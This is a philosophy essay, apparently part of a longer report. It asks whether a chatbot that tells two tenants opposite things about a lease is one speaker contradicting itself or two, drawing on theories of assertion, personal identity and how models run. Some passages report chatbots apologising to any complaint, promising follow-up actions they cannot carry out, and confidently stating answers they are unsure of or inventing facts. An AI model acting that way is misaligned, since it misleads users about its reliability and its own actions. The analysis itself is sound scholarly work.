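Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compares conversation to a game in which each hearer keeps score of what a speaker has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim. An assertion commits the speaker to a claim and licenses others to repeat it. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. No one keeps an official score, and nothing in the account resets people's scores when a conversation ends, so someone who overheard the letting agent make a claim on Monday can hold her to it on Friday.

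When the two tenants compare their answers, each can keep score for both. If we again assume a single speaker, both answers count as that speaker's, and the score includes incompatible commitments. Case A therefore contains a contradiction according to Brandom's scores but not Hamblin's stores, even though the facts and the speaker are the same.

The human case favours Brandom. The first section's letting agent, who stood by opposite answers to two tenants, contradicted herself, yet each of her commitment stores is consistent. Hamblin wrote his rules for single dialogues, so this is not a mistake on his part. But it means that the stores in Case A show no conflict because each covers only one dialogue, and this is no evidence that there were two speakers. We could carry a store over from one dialogue to the next, but we would first have to know whose store it was.

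Brandom's theory doesn't tell us that either. A scorekeeper has to decide which speaker gave the second answer before recording a contradiction. If the tenants attribute the answers to two speakers, they will record a disagreement instead.

Other accounts start from the speaker's mind. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces to G. E. Moore the idea that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it. On this view, a speaker who asserts incompatible things has inconsistent beliefs, changed her mind in between, or was insincere at least once. The conflicting answers are only evidence of one of these, and two speakers can give the same pair of answers with nothing wrong in either mind.

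Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) defends the knowledge norm, under which a person should assert only what she knows. Nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one of the lease answers breaks this norm. It would do so whoever gave it, and even if the other session had never taken place. The correct answer may break the norm too, because a speaker who could easily have said the opposite was arguably just lucky to be right. Williams and Bayne list rival norms that require belief, justification or truth instead, and each of these also applies to one assertion at a time.

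Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a stricter rule for machines. In high-stakes matters, a chatbot may give a flat yes or no only if it has a "certificate", meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Unless the certificates support exactly one side, the chatbot should answer "Undetermined". Each tenant's answer cited a clause that seemed to support it. Under this rule, if both citations counted as certificates, or if neither did, both tenants should have been told "Undetermined".

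On these norms, then, a misinformed tenant can complain about her answer without working out who the speaker was.

### Taking an answer back

Suppose the letting agent says no on Tuesday because she has reread the lease, but has forgotten that she said yes to someone on Monday. She has changed her mind without retracting her earlier answer, so Monday's tenant can still rely on it and ask her to defend it. Retraction concerns a speaker's obligations to others, which can remain after the speaker's opinion changes. A speaker can also retract a statement without a change of mind, as when a company withdraws one on legal advice while its directors still believe it.

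In Case D, too, the new answer comes with no withdrawal of the old one. Williams and Bayne think advanced chatbots are impressively good, though far from perfect, at defending, explaining and retracting claims and at not contradicting what they have just said.

Work on apologies helps show what a retraction requires. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology. In such an apology, among other things, the person apologising acknowledges the facts, is responsible for the wrong, conveys the apology to the victim, commits to not repeating the offence, and feels sorrow or guilt. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot apologise in this way and lack the moral agency for even a more modest genuine apology.

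Retraction requires less. An agent can take back her yes without feeling guilty or sharing any moral principles with the tenant. But some of Smith's features do seem to apply. A retraction has to identify the answer it withdraws, come from whoever holds the commitment, and reach the people who were relying on that answer. It also has to affect what the speaker says next, because someone who says they take a claim back and then repeats it unchanged hasn't retracted it.

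Chatbots often produce the words of a withdrawal without meeting the other conditions for one. At the start of a new conversation, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an answer it couldn't identify. It is also doubtful whether a new session has the standing to withdraw an old session's answer. Magnus and colleagues add that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A tenant who objected to a correct "no" might get an apology just as easily, and she couldn't learn anything about her lease from it.

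They accept, for the sake of argument, that users can usefully pretend that a chatbot makes assertions, because the pretence directs users' attention to the world. A pretend apology directs it only to the chatbot, and a pretend retraction directs it partly to each. "My earlier answer was wrong, because clause 9 charges two months' rent" gives the tenant something to check, even if no speaker has withdrawn anything. But the pretence can't release anyone from a commitment.

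A promise to do better is hard for a chatbot to keep. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises of later action that the chatbot's tools and software can't carry out, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a program that won't run again until the user writes. The study tested models on 293 follow-up requests. When the models had no suitable tool and no information about what they could do, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses and a leading model in 4.4%. "From now on I'll tell other tenants the right answer" would also be an empty promise, because no session in this report's cases passes information to another. A withdrawal can affect later answers in the same session, because it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce them.

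In Case C, the user replaced the yes by pressing a button, and the speaker didn't withdraw it. Still, when you ask a person to try again, you normally take the second attempt as a substitute for the first. If regenerating works the same way, the yes no longer stands when the no appears, and Case C contains no contradiction even if one speaker gave both answers. A user who regenerates to get a second opinion, and keeps the first answer in mind, has a stronger reason to call the two answers a contradiction.

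### Does chance excuse the speaker?

Suppose the letting agent secretly tosses a coin before each meeting, gives the two tenants opposite answers and stands by both. She has still contradicted herself, because she made a claim about the lease to each of them. If she had tossed the coin in front of them and announced "Heads, so we'll say yes", neither tenant could have taken the yes as a claim about the lease. A chatbot is more like the agent who tosses in secret, because it cites a clause and doesn't mention that its answer was randomly sampled.

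A slip of the tongue would be a better excuse for a contradiction. Someone who says "yes" when she means "no" usually corrects herself as soon as she notices, but when a model starts with an unlikely word, the sentences that follow tend to support it.

People also change their answers with little cause. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, people took the same side in consecutive interviews only slightly more often than if they had answered by coin toss. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion on those questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability.

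In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a different explanation for why people's answers change between interviews. Most people hold several considerations on an issue, some for and some against, and they answer from whichever few come to mind at that moment. Recent events, the wording of the question and the questions before it affect which ones come to mind. As an invented example, suppose someone has seven considerations in favour of a policy and three against, draws three at random and goes with the majority. There are 120 ways to draw three from ten, and 98 of them contain at least two in favour, so she says yes about 82% of the time. The chance that her answers in two interviews conflict is 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 30%.

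A respondent's changing answers are very similar to the variation that sampling and prompt sensitivity produce in a chatbot. They are a reason to doubt that she has a firm opinion, but nobody concludes from them that she is two people. By the same reasoning, random variation between two sessions doesn't show that there are two speakers.

A mix of answers doesn't show that the sessions share one speaker either. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 interviews produce a yes. The interviewers might have met 1,000 people, 700 of whom always say yes, or they might have met the same person 1,000 times, with a 0.7 probability of a yes each time. The total fits both cases. Converse could separate them because the interviewers knew from names and addresses, rather than from the answers, when they had gone back to the same person. With a chatbot, we are still trying to find out what counts as going back to the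 same speaker.

The comparison is also limited by timing. A respondent who switches sides after two years has usually not contradicted herself, because nobody expects an answer given to a pollster in 1956 to stand in 1958. But two chatbot sessions can run in the same second, and then the passage of time can't explain a conflict between them.

### Beliefs kept apart

Answers that change with the wording of a question resemble what philosophers call fragmented belief. David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. He had never brought all three beliefs to mind together. He relied on different ones in different situations, and he corrected the conflict when he noticed it. Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation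 can help a fallible thinker, because a mistake in one fragment does not spread to the rest.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), describe such a person with a table that lists which information she can use for which task. For example, someone who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" may agree at once that "dreamt" is one. She can use the information for the second task but not the first.

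Model Y in the last section, whose answer depended mostly on the wording, would need a table with one row for each wording. A single speaker with fragmented beliefs could therefore produce Case B, so opposite answers to two wordings don't prove that there are two speakers. Fragmentation explains Case A less well, because both tenants typed the same words. Both answers come from the same row, and something else, such as chance, has to explain the difference.

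A speaker whose beliefs are fragmented can still contradict itself. If Lewis had told one visitor that the street and the railway were parallel and another that they met at right angles, he would have contradicted himself, even though he was sincere both times.

Fragmentation also can't prove that there is only one speaker, because the idea assumes a single owner of the fragments. We count Lewis's beliefs as his for other reasons: one body acted on all of them, and he revised them once he had put them side by side. The answers from two sessions stay separate unless a user pastes one into the other session. In Case D, they are already in one text. A speaker who leaves that conflict unresolved resembles a Lewis who looked at the map, saw that his three beliefs conflicted and kept them all.

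### If chatbots assert nothing

Everything so far assumes that the chatbot's answers are assertions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) deny this, arguing that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and if the people it deals with can impose sanctions on it. Models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second.

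According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning a speaker requires that other people keep track of its credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last point with a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report bad readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it has nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot responds to criticism or has anything to lose.

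Others deny that chatbots assert anything because they think the models lack mental states or abilities that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann among those who hold that chatbots have no intentions and so perform no speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as asserting or promising). Similarly, ants whose tracks happened to spell out a true sentence would not be asserting it. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, agrees that the design of chatbots gives us no good reason to credit them with beliefs or intentions, but finds this hard to reconcile with how well they converse. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot understand causes, and therefore cannot understand other minds in the way speech acts require.

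*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, which the first section cited for its reply to Bernard Williams, also denies that current models assert, on moral grounds. It argues that a cooperative speaker respects the hearer by taking her aims into account, and that we owe the same kind of respect to anyone who shows it to us. We owe a language model no such respect, so it can't be showing us any, and therefore can't cooperate in the way assertion requires. A critic could reply that a program might be reliably disposed to serve our aims without our owing it anything. The paper also uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech that passes on knowledge in the way people do at their best.

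The evidence on whether models understand what asserting involves is mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which are absurd to assert even though both halves may be true. Such a sentence makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and then commenting on it. When the researchers presented it this way, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and by 40 with it off, far more than for an ordinary sentence. So the models' judgements depended on whether anyone was asserting anything. But their judgements about speakers didn't match what they would say in the speaker's place, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

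Williams and Bayne take a middle position. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" She understands some of what she is saying and responds to some corrections, but she lacks much of what an adult brings to an assertion. They call this kind of speech proto-assertion, and they think most of the objections show that chatbots have the relevant abilities only in part. If they are right, a chatbot can contradict itself only in a weakened sense, but this doesn't settle how many speakers there are. A toddler who says "Zoo!" to one parent and "Park!" to the other is still one speaker, even though she may not owe anyone a retraction.

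Fintan Mallory describes talking with chatbots as a kind of make-believe in which the user imagines a character who can assert things. Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot too much like a calculator. If Mallory is right, whether the tenants' chatbot contradicted itself depends on whether they imagine one character or two, and there may be no further fact to discover. On another view, the chatbot speaks for someone else, as a child does when her father sends her to buy flour, so the relevant speaker is whoever sent it. Williams and Bayne doubt that anyone plays the father's role in an ordinary chat.

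People may still treat the answers as assertions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that if a chatbot's output is supposed to emulate communication, we can't help describing it in terms that imply commitments.

Even if the output contains no assertions of any kind, the tenants' two answers are still incompatible. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and so can be true or false, without any intention or understanding behind them. One of the tenants has therefore received a false sentence about her lease. The number of sources also matters for trust, as it does with advisers. Opposite readings from one thermometer are a reason to stop using it, whereas opposite readings from two may mean only that one is broken.

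## Is each conversation a separate speaker?

Philosophers who have asked what a person is talking to when she uses a chatbot have tended to answer that it is the conversation, or something close to it. If they are right, the two tenants consulted two advisers who disagree, and neither adviser contradicted itself. Hamblin takes the participants in a dialogue as given, so his separate commitment stores do not support this view. Better support comes from how the software runs and from what a speaker must be able to do.

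### From the model to the thread

David Chalmers begins *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) with the hundreds of emails he has received from people who have talked to a chatbot for weeks or months. They often believe that a new being has emerged from their conversations, and often name it. Chalmers speaks of a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, without assuming that these people are right or that chatbots have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever is happening inside it. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the layout of a flat, and a session that tells a tenant she can leave early and then helps her plan the move has a quasi-belief that she can leave early. We can therefore try to count such systems without first settling whether any of them thinks.

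*Where is the Mind?* lists five conditions that Chalmers places on an interlocutor, meaning whatever it is that we are talking to:

- Interactivity: it really does process the user's messages and produce the replies.
- Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that a theory gives it are the ones it appears to have.
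- Unity: it is a single system.

Chalmers thinks the model is a poor candidate for the speaker. In the abstract, a model is a mathematical function, and a function doesn't process anything until a computer runs it. It also stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas whatever the tenant is talking to seems to learn about her flat as she describes it. Even a running model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires seems to fit it.

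The hardware doesn't give each conversation its own speaker either. Derek Shiller, in an article for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explains that processors are too expensive for a company to leave idle while one customer thinks of her next message. Each processor therefore works on many conversations almost at once, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different machines. Shiller calls what we converse with "a series of clones" and compares it to an agency of identical writers who help customers write scripts. Whichever writer is free adds the next line to a customer's script, and may write ten words for other customers between each word of that line.

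If the writers were the speakers, one writer might have told the first tenant yes and the second tenant no, while in Case D two writers might have given one tenant both answers. Which answers came from the same speaker would depend on which machines were free. In a 2025 paper, Shiller recommends looking first for the pattern of activity that a mind would need, then for the machines that carry it out, however scattered they are.

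That approach leads to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists something similar among the things a chatbot's "I" might refer to, namely the model together with the suspended state of one conversation. "Suspended" fits because nothing runs while the tenant is making tea, yet she can come back and carry on.

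Chalmers goes further, because a service may change models partway through a conversation, for instance from a fast one to one that reasons at length, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), he calls one instance the successor of another if it receives the other's conversation history, up to the latest exchange, as its own context. A thread is a series of instances, each the successor of the one before.

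The tenants' sessions both start with an empty history, and neither receives anything from the other, so they belong to different threads. They are also different virtual instances. The thread and virtual-instance views give different counts only when a service changes models within one conversation.

### Does even one conversation have a lasting speaker?

Jonathan Birch thinks these views find too much unity in a conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that every step is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next. He compares this to British patients, who used to see the same family doctor each time and now see whoever is available. Good notes help the next doctor, but she is still a different person. If Birch is right, the yes and the no in Case D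 come from different speakers, or from none, and even the control case contains no self-contradiction.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin reply that much more than a transcript connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it computes and stores pairs of number lists at many points in the network. One list, the key, works like an index entry, and the other, the value, holds the information. To predict a later token, the model compares a third list, the query, with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin call these links attention streams. In Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 streams, because each of the 80 layers has 8 attention heads and each head has a stream from each of the 100 earlier tokens. Each stream carries 128 numbers.

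Some of this information resembles an intention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the first word of that line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Other streams carry something like beliefs, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. If the same thing happens in the lease example, the reading of a clause that led the model to say yes may still be shaping its replies when the tenant asks about her deposit. No such information passes from her session to the other tenant's.

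Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether altering the stored numbers changes a chatbot's answers when the text stays the same. They gave an open model, Qwen 3 32B, a conversation in which the chatbot had come to describe itself as conscious. They then altered the stored keys and values for the chatbot's past replies, but not the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a "language model" every time. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model, but it suggests that later answers depend on the stored numbers as well as on the text.

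Birch still has a point when a conversation moves to another machine. The new machine usually rebuilds the stored numbers from the transcript, because moving them would take too many resources. At that moment the transcript is all that survives of the conversation, and together with the weights it determines almost everything in the rebuilt states. But the comparison with doctors is weakest here, because a new doctor brings her own training and memories to the notes, whereas the same model with the same transcript ends up in nearly the same state as before. For the comparison to hold, the new doctor would have to be an exact duplicate of the first, copied before the first appointment, who then relived every appointment.

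Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this makes one virtual instance with interruptions or a new instance at every move. Either way, the program that produces the "no" in Case D has the earlier "yes" in its context, marked as the chatbot's own reply, and could have defended it or taken it back. Someone who follows Birch has to describe Case D as a new speaker overruling an earlier one without saying so. That description is possible, but the tenant would have much the same complaint.

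Congdon divides conversations even more finely. He points out that software could switch between two companies' models at every token and the text would probably still make sense, so threads exist at the level of single tokens if they exist at all. Whatever bears a commitment, though, has to last long enough for somebody to challenge it. A speaker that lasted for one token could say "Yes", but it would be gone before it could cite the clause or a tenant could ask "Are you sure?"

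### Counting speakers by coherence

Another argument for separate speakers relies on interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots. They look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to. They choose instances, and suggest that each one tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and also pursues whatever goals its prompt sets.

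The lease example shows why this view is appealing. If we say that the first tenant's session believes she can leave without penalty, we can predict that it will encourage her to give notice and won't tell her to save up for a fee. The same hypothesis would lead to wrong predictions about the second session. If we treat the two sessions as one believer that holds both views, we can't predict what either will advise.

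Jacob Andreas made a similar point with a toy example in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author with different beliefs about which statements were true. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them. The collection as a whole was incoherent, but the model learned to produce individually coherent articles and could write as a particular type of author on command. So a model with no consistent view of the world can still produce single texts that each have one. Unlike the tenants' sessions, however, the authors in this example had different beliefs from the start.

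This kind of argument can easily become circular. If we count speakers by sorting answers into coherent sets, incompatible answers always go into different sets, so by definition no speaker can contradict itself. We would also have to count the letting agent as two people, one for each tenant she advised, and David Lewis as several, because his beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway conflicted. In Case D, we would have to count a new speaker as soon as the chatbot said no.

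To check whether a theory has this fault, suppose that both tenants got a yes and everything else stayed the same. If the number of speakers falls from two to one, the theory's count depends on the answers. On the thread view there are still two speakers, who now agree, because no history has passed between the sessions. The thread view also allows a speaker to contradict itself, since a thread continues through Case D whatever the chatbot says there. Goldstein and Lederman's approach is more vulnerable to the objection. They can reply that they require a good overall prediction of behaviour, which is possible even when a few beliefs are inconsistent. But if one believer can be somewhat inconsistent, one wrong answer about a lease is hardly enough to show that there are two believers.

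The case against treating the model as the speaker is partly circular. One reason Chalmers gives for rejecting this view is that the model's behaviour is inconsistent across contexts. Anyone who rules out the model for that reason can't then claim to have discovered that it never contradicts itself. The inconsistency is also a matter of degree. Graham and colleagues found that models took the same position every time on most of their clear questions, so one set of beliefs would describe most of a model's sessions fairly well. Models vary far more when they change persona, which is why the model-persona view groups sessions by persona.

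The best case for separate speakers therefore relies on memory and leaves coherence out of the count.

### Could the second session answer for the first?

The second tenant's session cannot defend or retract the yes given to the first tenant. It has no record of that answer and no way to reach the person who relied on it. If the second tenant mentions the answer, the session has only her word that it was given. It seems unfair to hold a speaker to a claim it had no means of knowing about, so the claim must belong to another speaker. We can call this the argument from access.

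The first session is in a much better position to retract its answer. If the company has kept the conversation, the first tenant can reopen it, paste in the clause about the penalty and ask whether the session was right to say yes. The session can then identify the answer, withdraw it and tell the person who was relying on it. Doing so would meet most of the conditions for a retraction that the last section drew from work on apologies, and only this session can meet them.

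But the letting agent who forgot saying yes on Monday was still answerable for it. So a speaker can be committed to an earlier statement without currently having access to it, and the argument needs revising.

In 1785, Thomas Reid argued against the theory that memory makes us who we are by imagining a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. The young officer still remembered the flogging. Later defenders of the theory answered that the general needn't remember the boy's experiences directly, as long as a chain of overlapping memories connects them. Such a chain connects the forgetful agent on Tuesday to the agent who said yes on Monday, because she remembers most of Monday, but no chain connects the two tenants' sessions.

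The general's problem can also arise for chatbots. When a conversation becomes very long, software may drop the oldest messages from the text the model receives to make room for new ones, and the yes can be among them. Under the simple argument from access, the speaker would then no longer be committed to the yes, even partway through the same conversation. Under the repaired version, the speaker would still be committed to it, because each step had most of the previous step's history.

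The repaired version still depends on a disputed theory of what makes someone the same person. If an accident left the agent with no memory of her life before Wednesday, we would blame her less for Monday's bad advice, but most of us would still call it hers. If she recovered enough to work, we might ask her to write to the tenant. This is easier to explain if bodies make us who we are than if psychological connections do.

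Chalmers uses the example of the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure gives some people one self for work and another for home, with separate memories. If a worker tells a colleague one thing at the office and tells a neighbour the opposite at home, two people have disagreed on a psychological view, while on a physical view one man has contradicted himself. Chalmers leans towards the psychological view for both humans and AI systems, but he doesn't try to settle the dispute. The two chatbot sessions are even less connected than the two selves in the series, because the office self at least remembers the previous day at work.

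A chatbot has no body, but its sessions share lasting weights, which produced both the yes and the no. Someone who thinks of the weights as the chatbot's counterpart to a body will say that the second session has merely forgotten the yes. The argument from access doesn't refute this view, because it shows only that the second session can't do what an answerable speaker does on its own. Both sessions could still be parts of a larger speaker.

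Access isn't sufficient for commitment either. Rethink Priorities notes that developers who use a model through an API can insert their own lines for the assistant into the transcript. If a developer inserted a yes that no model had produced, it would have the same place in the session's history as a real one, and the session might go on to defend it or apologise for it. If the session defended the yes, it would arguably be committed to it from then on, much as a person can adopt a claim that someone else wrote for her, but it still wouldn't have made the original claim. To say which answers a speaker gave, we need to know what produced the words as well as what can read them.

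### Can exact copies disagree?

Two human advisers who disagree usually have different information, training or judgement. In Case A, the tenants' sessions start from the same weights and instructions and receive the same question. There is no relevant difference between them until chance or a rounding error leads to a different word. This looks more like one adviser who can't decide than two advisers who disagree.

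That is a fair description of the cause, but people can disagree without having different evidence. Suppose someone makes a perfect copy of the letting agent, and the original and the copy read the same lease in separate offices. Each finds the question close, but one answers yes and the other no. They now disagree, even though there was no difference between them when they sat down. It is a disagreement because there are two people, each of whom will defend her own answer from then on.

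The sessions also differ once each contains an answer. One continues from a yes and a clause that supports it, the other from a no and a different clause. If each tenant asks a follow-up question, the replies will tend to rely on different readings of the lease, so a difference with a trivial cause can affect every later reply.

The objection is stronger if it is about how much we can learn from the disagreement. When two independent experts disagree, we may learn that the evidence supports more than one view, whereas a chance disagreement between two copies mostly tells us that their shared method is unreliable on this question. Agreement between copies is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the copies' errors may be correlated.

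It is also weaker in Case B, where the sessions received different wordings. If the model's answer depends mostly on the wording, as with model Y, each session may have strongly tended towards the answer it gave. In that case, the sessions don't resemble one adviser who can't decide, even though the wording was a bad reason for their answers to differ.

### When one conversation splits

Case C is harder to describe because both answers follow the same earlier conversation. We can add an exchange in which the tenant asks how much notice the lease requires and the chatbot says two months. She then asks whether she can leave early without a penalty, and the chatbot says yes. She presses "regenerate", and it says no.

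Both answers continue from the same text, including the claim about two months' notice. Each continuation is, by Chalmers's definition, a successor of the same earlier instance. But if both were the same speaker as the one who said "two months", they would also be the same speaker as each other, and neither has access to the other's answer.

Philosophers have discussed a human version of this problem, known as fission, for decades. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his identical brothers. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit argues that it would be arbitrary to say only one of them is him, and that they can't both be him because they are two different people. He concludes that psychological connection and continuity, which he calls relation R, matter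 here rather than identity. Relation R can hold between one person and two successors.

David Lewis offers a different solution in *Survival and Identity* (1976). He treats a person as a series of stages over time, just as a bus route is a series of stops. Two routes can share their first five stops and then separate. On this account, two people were present before the operation and shared every stage up to it. We would have counted them as one at the time because we usually count people by their present stages.

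The two accounts agree about which commitments the branches have, although they explain them differently:

| Claim | Branch that says yes | Branch that says no | Parfit's explanation | Lewis's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lease requires two months' notice" | Committed | Committed | Both continue the earlier speaker fully, so both inherit the claim | Two speakers shared the stage that made the claim |
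| "You can leave early without a penalty" | Committed | Not committed | Made after the split, by one successor | Made at a stage that only one speaker has |
| "You can't leave early without a penalty" | Not committed | Committed | Made after the split, by the other successor | Made at a stage that only the other speaker has |

Neither author was writing about chatbots, and applying their accounts to assertions takes an extra step. Parfit suggested that a commitment might weaken as a person's psychological connections to her past self weaken. But in Case C both branches have the whole earlier conversation, and each is tied to it as strongly as if the tenant had never pressed the button. So if an ordinary continuation of the conversation would be answerable for "two months", both branches are too.

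A debt would raise a difficulty here, because a man who owes £100 and then divides in two shouldn't owe his creditor £200. Commitments to the truth of a claim don't raise it, since two speakers can defend the same claim as easily as one. Retraction is less simple, because one speaker can take back a sentence while the other still stands by it. If the tenant shows the second branch a clause that requires three months' notice, it may withdraw "two months". If the product lets her go back to the first branch, she will find that the claim still stands there.

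Lewis's account has the odd result that the number of speakers before a split depends on what happens afterwards. If the tenant presses "regenerate" ten times, there are eleven continuations, so eleven speakers must already have said "two months". Lewis could reply, as he did about people, that we would rightly have counted one speaker at the time. Parfit's account leaves less to explain, because we can list what each branch inherits without deciding how many speakers there were before the split.

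Parfit also imagines someone who can divide his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam. Each half tries a different method, then the halves reunite and he writes up the better result. If they had reached opposite answers, he would remember both and have to choose between them. The branches in Case C never reunite, and only the tenant can compare them. So on the conversation view, Case C contains two speakers who agree about the notice period and disagree about the penalty. Neither speaker contradicts itself, even if the tenant keeps the first answer as a second opinion.

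Case A may involve some branching too. Serving software can save its computation on a system prompt and reuse it for other users whose sessions begin the same way, so the two tenants' sessions may share some actual computation. That shared computation covers only the company's instructions. The chatbot hasn't asserted anything by then, so the sessions start with no shared commitments.

### Verdicts on Cases A, B and D

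On the conversation view, two speakers disagree in both Case A and Case B, however similar or short the sessions are. In Case B, the change of wording may help to explain why they disagree.

In Case D, one speaker contradicts itself if the same model answers throughout. If the service changes models between the yes and the no, the two main versions of the view disagree. For Chalmers, the thread continues, so the speaker has contradicted itself. Beckmann and Butlin say the conversation contains two minds in succession, because the new model can't use the old one's keys and values and has to build its own from the transcript. A model that took over from Claude after "His hunger" would have those words but not Claude's plan to end on "rabbit", so it might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit".

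That may be the right way to count minds, but it is better to assign commitments by thread. The tenant had no sign that anything had changed, and the new model received the yes marked as the chatbot's own reply. If a change of models cancelled earlier commitments, a company could release its chatbot from any answer by routing the next message to another model. The thread view prevents this within a conversation. But on this view, a new session isn't bound by anything the chatbot asserted in earlier ones, even when the same person opens it a minute later to ask the same question about the same lease.

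## If the weights are the speaker, do they contradict themselves?

A new session carries nothing over from earlier conversations, but it runs on the same weights. If the two tenants were talking to the weights, one speaker gave both answers and withdrew neither. The answers conflict, but the speaker may still hold a consistent opinion about the lease, or none at all, so it helps to ask first what view the weights might contain.

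### What a 70% yes could mean

Suppose a model answers yes to the lease question in 70% of sessions and no in the rest. There are three ways to interpret this.

- The model holds one uncertain opinion. It treats yes as 70% likely to be right, and each session turns that into a flat yes or a flat no, which overstates how sure the model is.
- The model holds no opinion. The mix of answers might reflect how often "yes" follows questions of this kind in the training text, and have nothing to do with this lease.
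- The model holds incompatible opinions, and different contexts bring out different ones. It is confident each time.

The model's own state is inconsistent only if it holds incompatible opinions. Giving yes a 70% chance and no a 30% chance is consistent, and a model with no opinion has no opinions to conflict. But a speaker with a consistent opinion can still make contradictory assertions. If a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, and tells one caller "It will rain" and another "It won't", she has contradicted herself even though her opinion never changed. Likewise, if both lease answers count as the model's assertions, the model has contradicted itself even if it held a single, uncertain opinion. It could have avoided this by telling both tenants "probably".

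The readings lead to different predictions. If the model has an uncertain opinion, it should give "Would I owe a penalty?" a 30% chance of a yes, and its confidence should change when someone edits the relevant clause. If it has no opinion, we have no reason to expect either. If it has incompatible opinions, it should answer yes almost every time in some contexts and no almost every time in others, like model Y, whose answer depended mostly on the wording. That pattern, like fragmented belief in people, fits Case B better than Case A. However, a model that reasons before it answers writes part of its own context, so identical prompts can lead to different contexts before it answers.

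### Do the probabilities track the truth?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives yes a 70% chance, yes is correct about 70% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was well calibrated before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less so afterwards.

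Calibration is evidence that a model has an uncertain opinion, but sampling makes its answers less accurate than that opinion allows. On questions where it gives yes a 70% probability, a calibrated model that always said yes would be right 70% of the time. If it samples, it correctly says yes 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and correctly says no 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so it is right only 58% of the time. Each tenant gets an unqualified yes or no that deserves even less confidence than the model's opinion would justify.

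Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one reason why models answer flatly even when they are unsure. Most tests award a mark for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall.

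Calibration can't show that a model has an opinion about any particular lease, though. Suppose 70% of standard leases let tenants leave early without a penalty. A model that answered yes 70% of the time without reading the lease would be perfectly calibrated over many leases, but it would have no opinion about any one of them.

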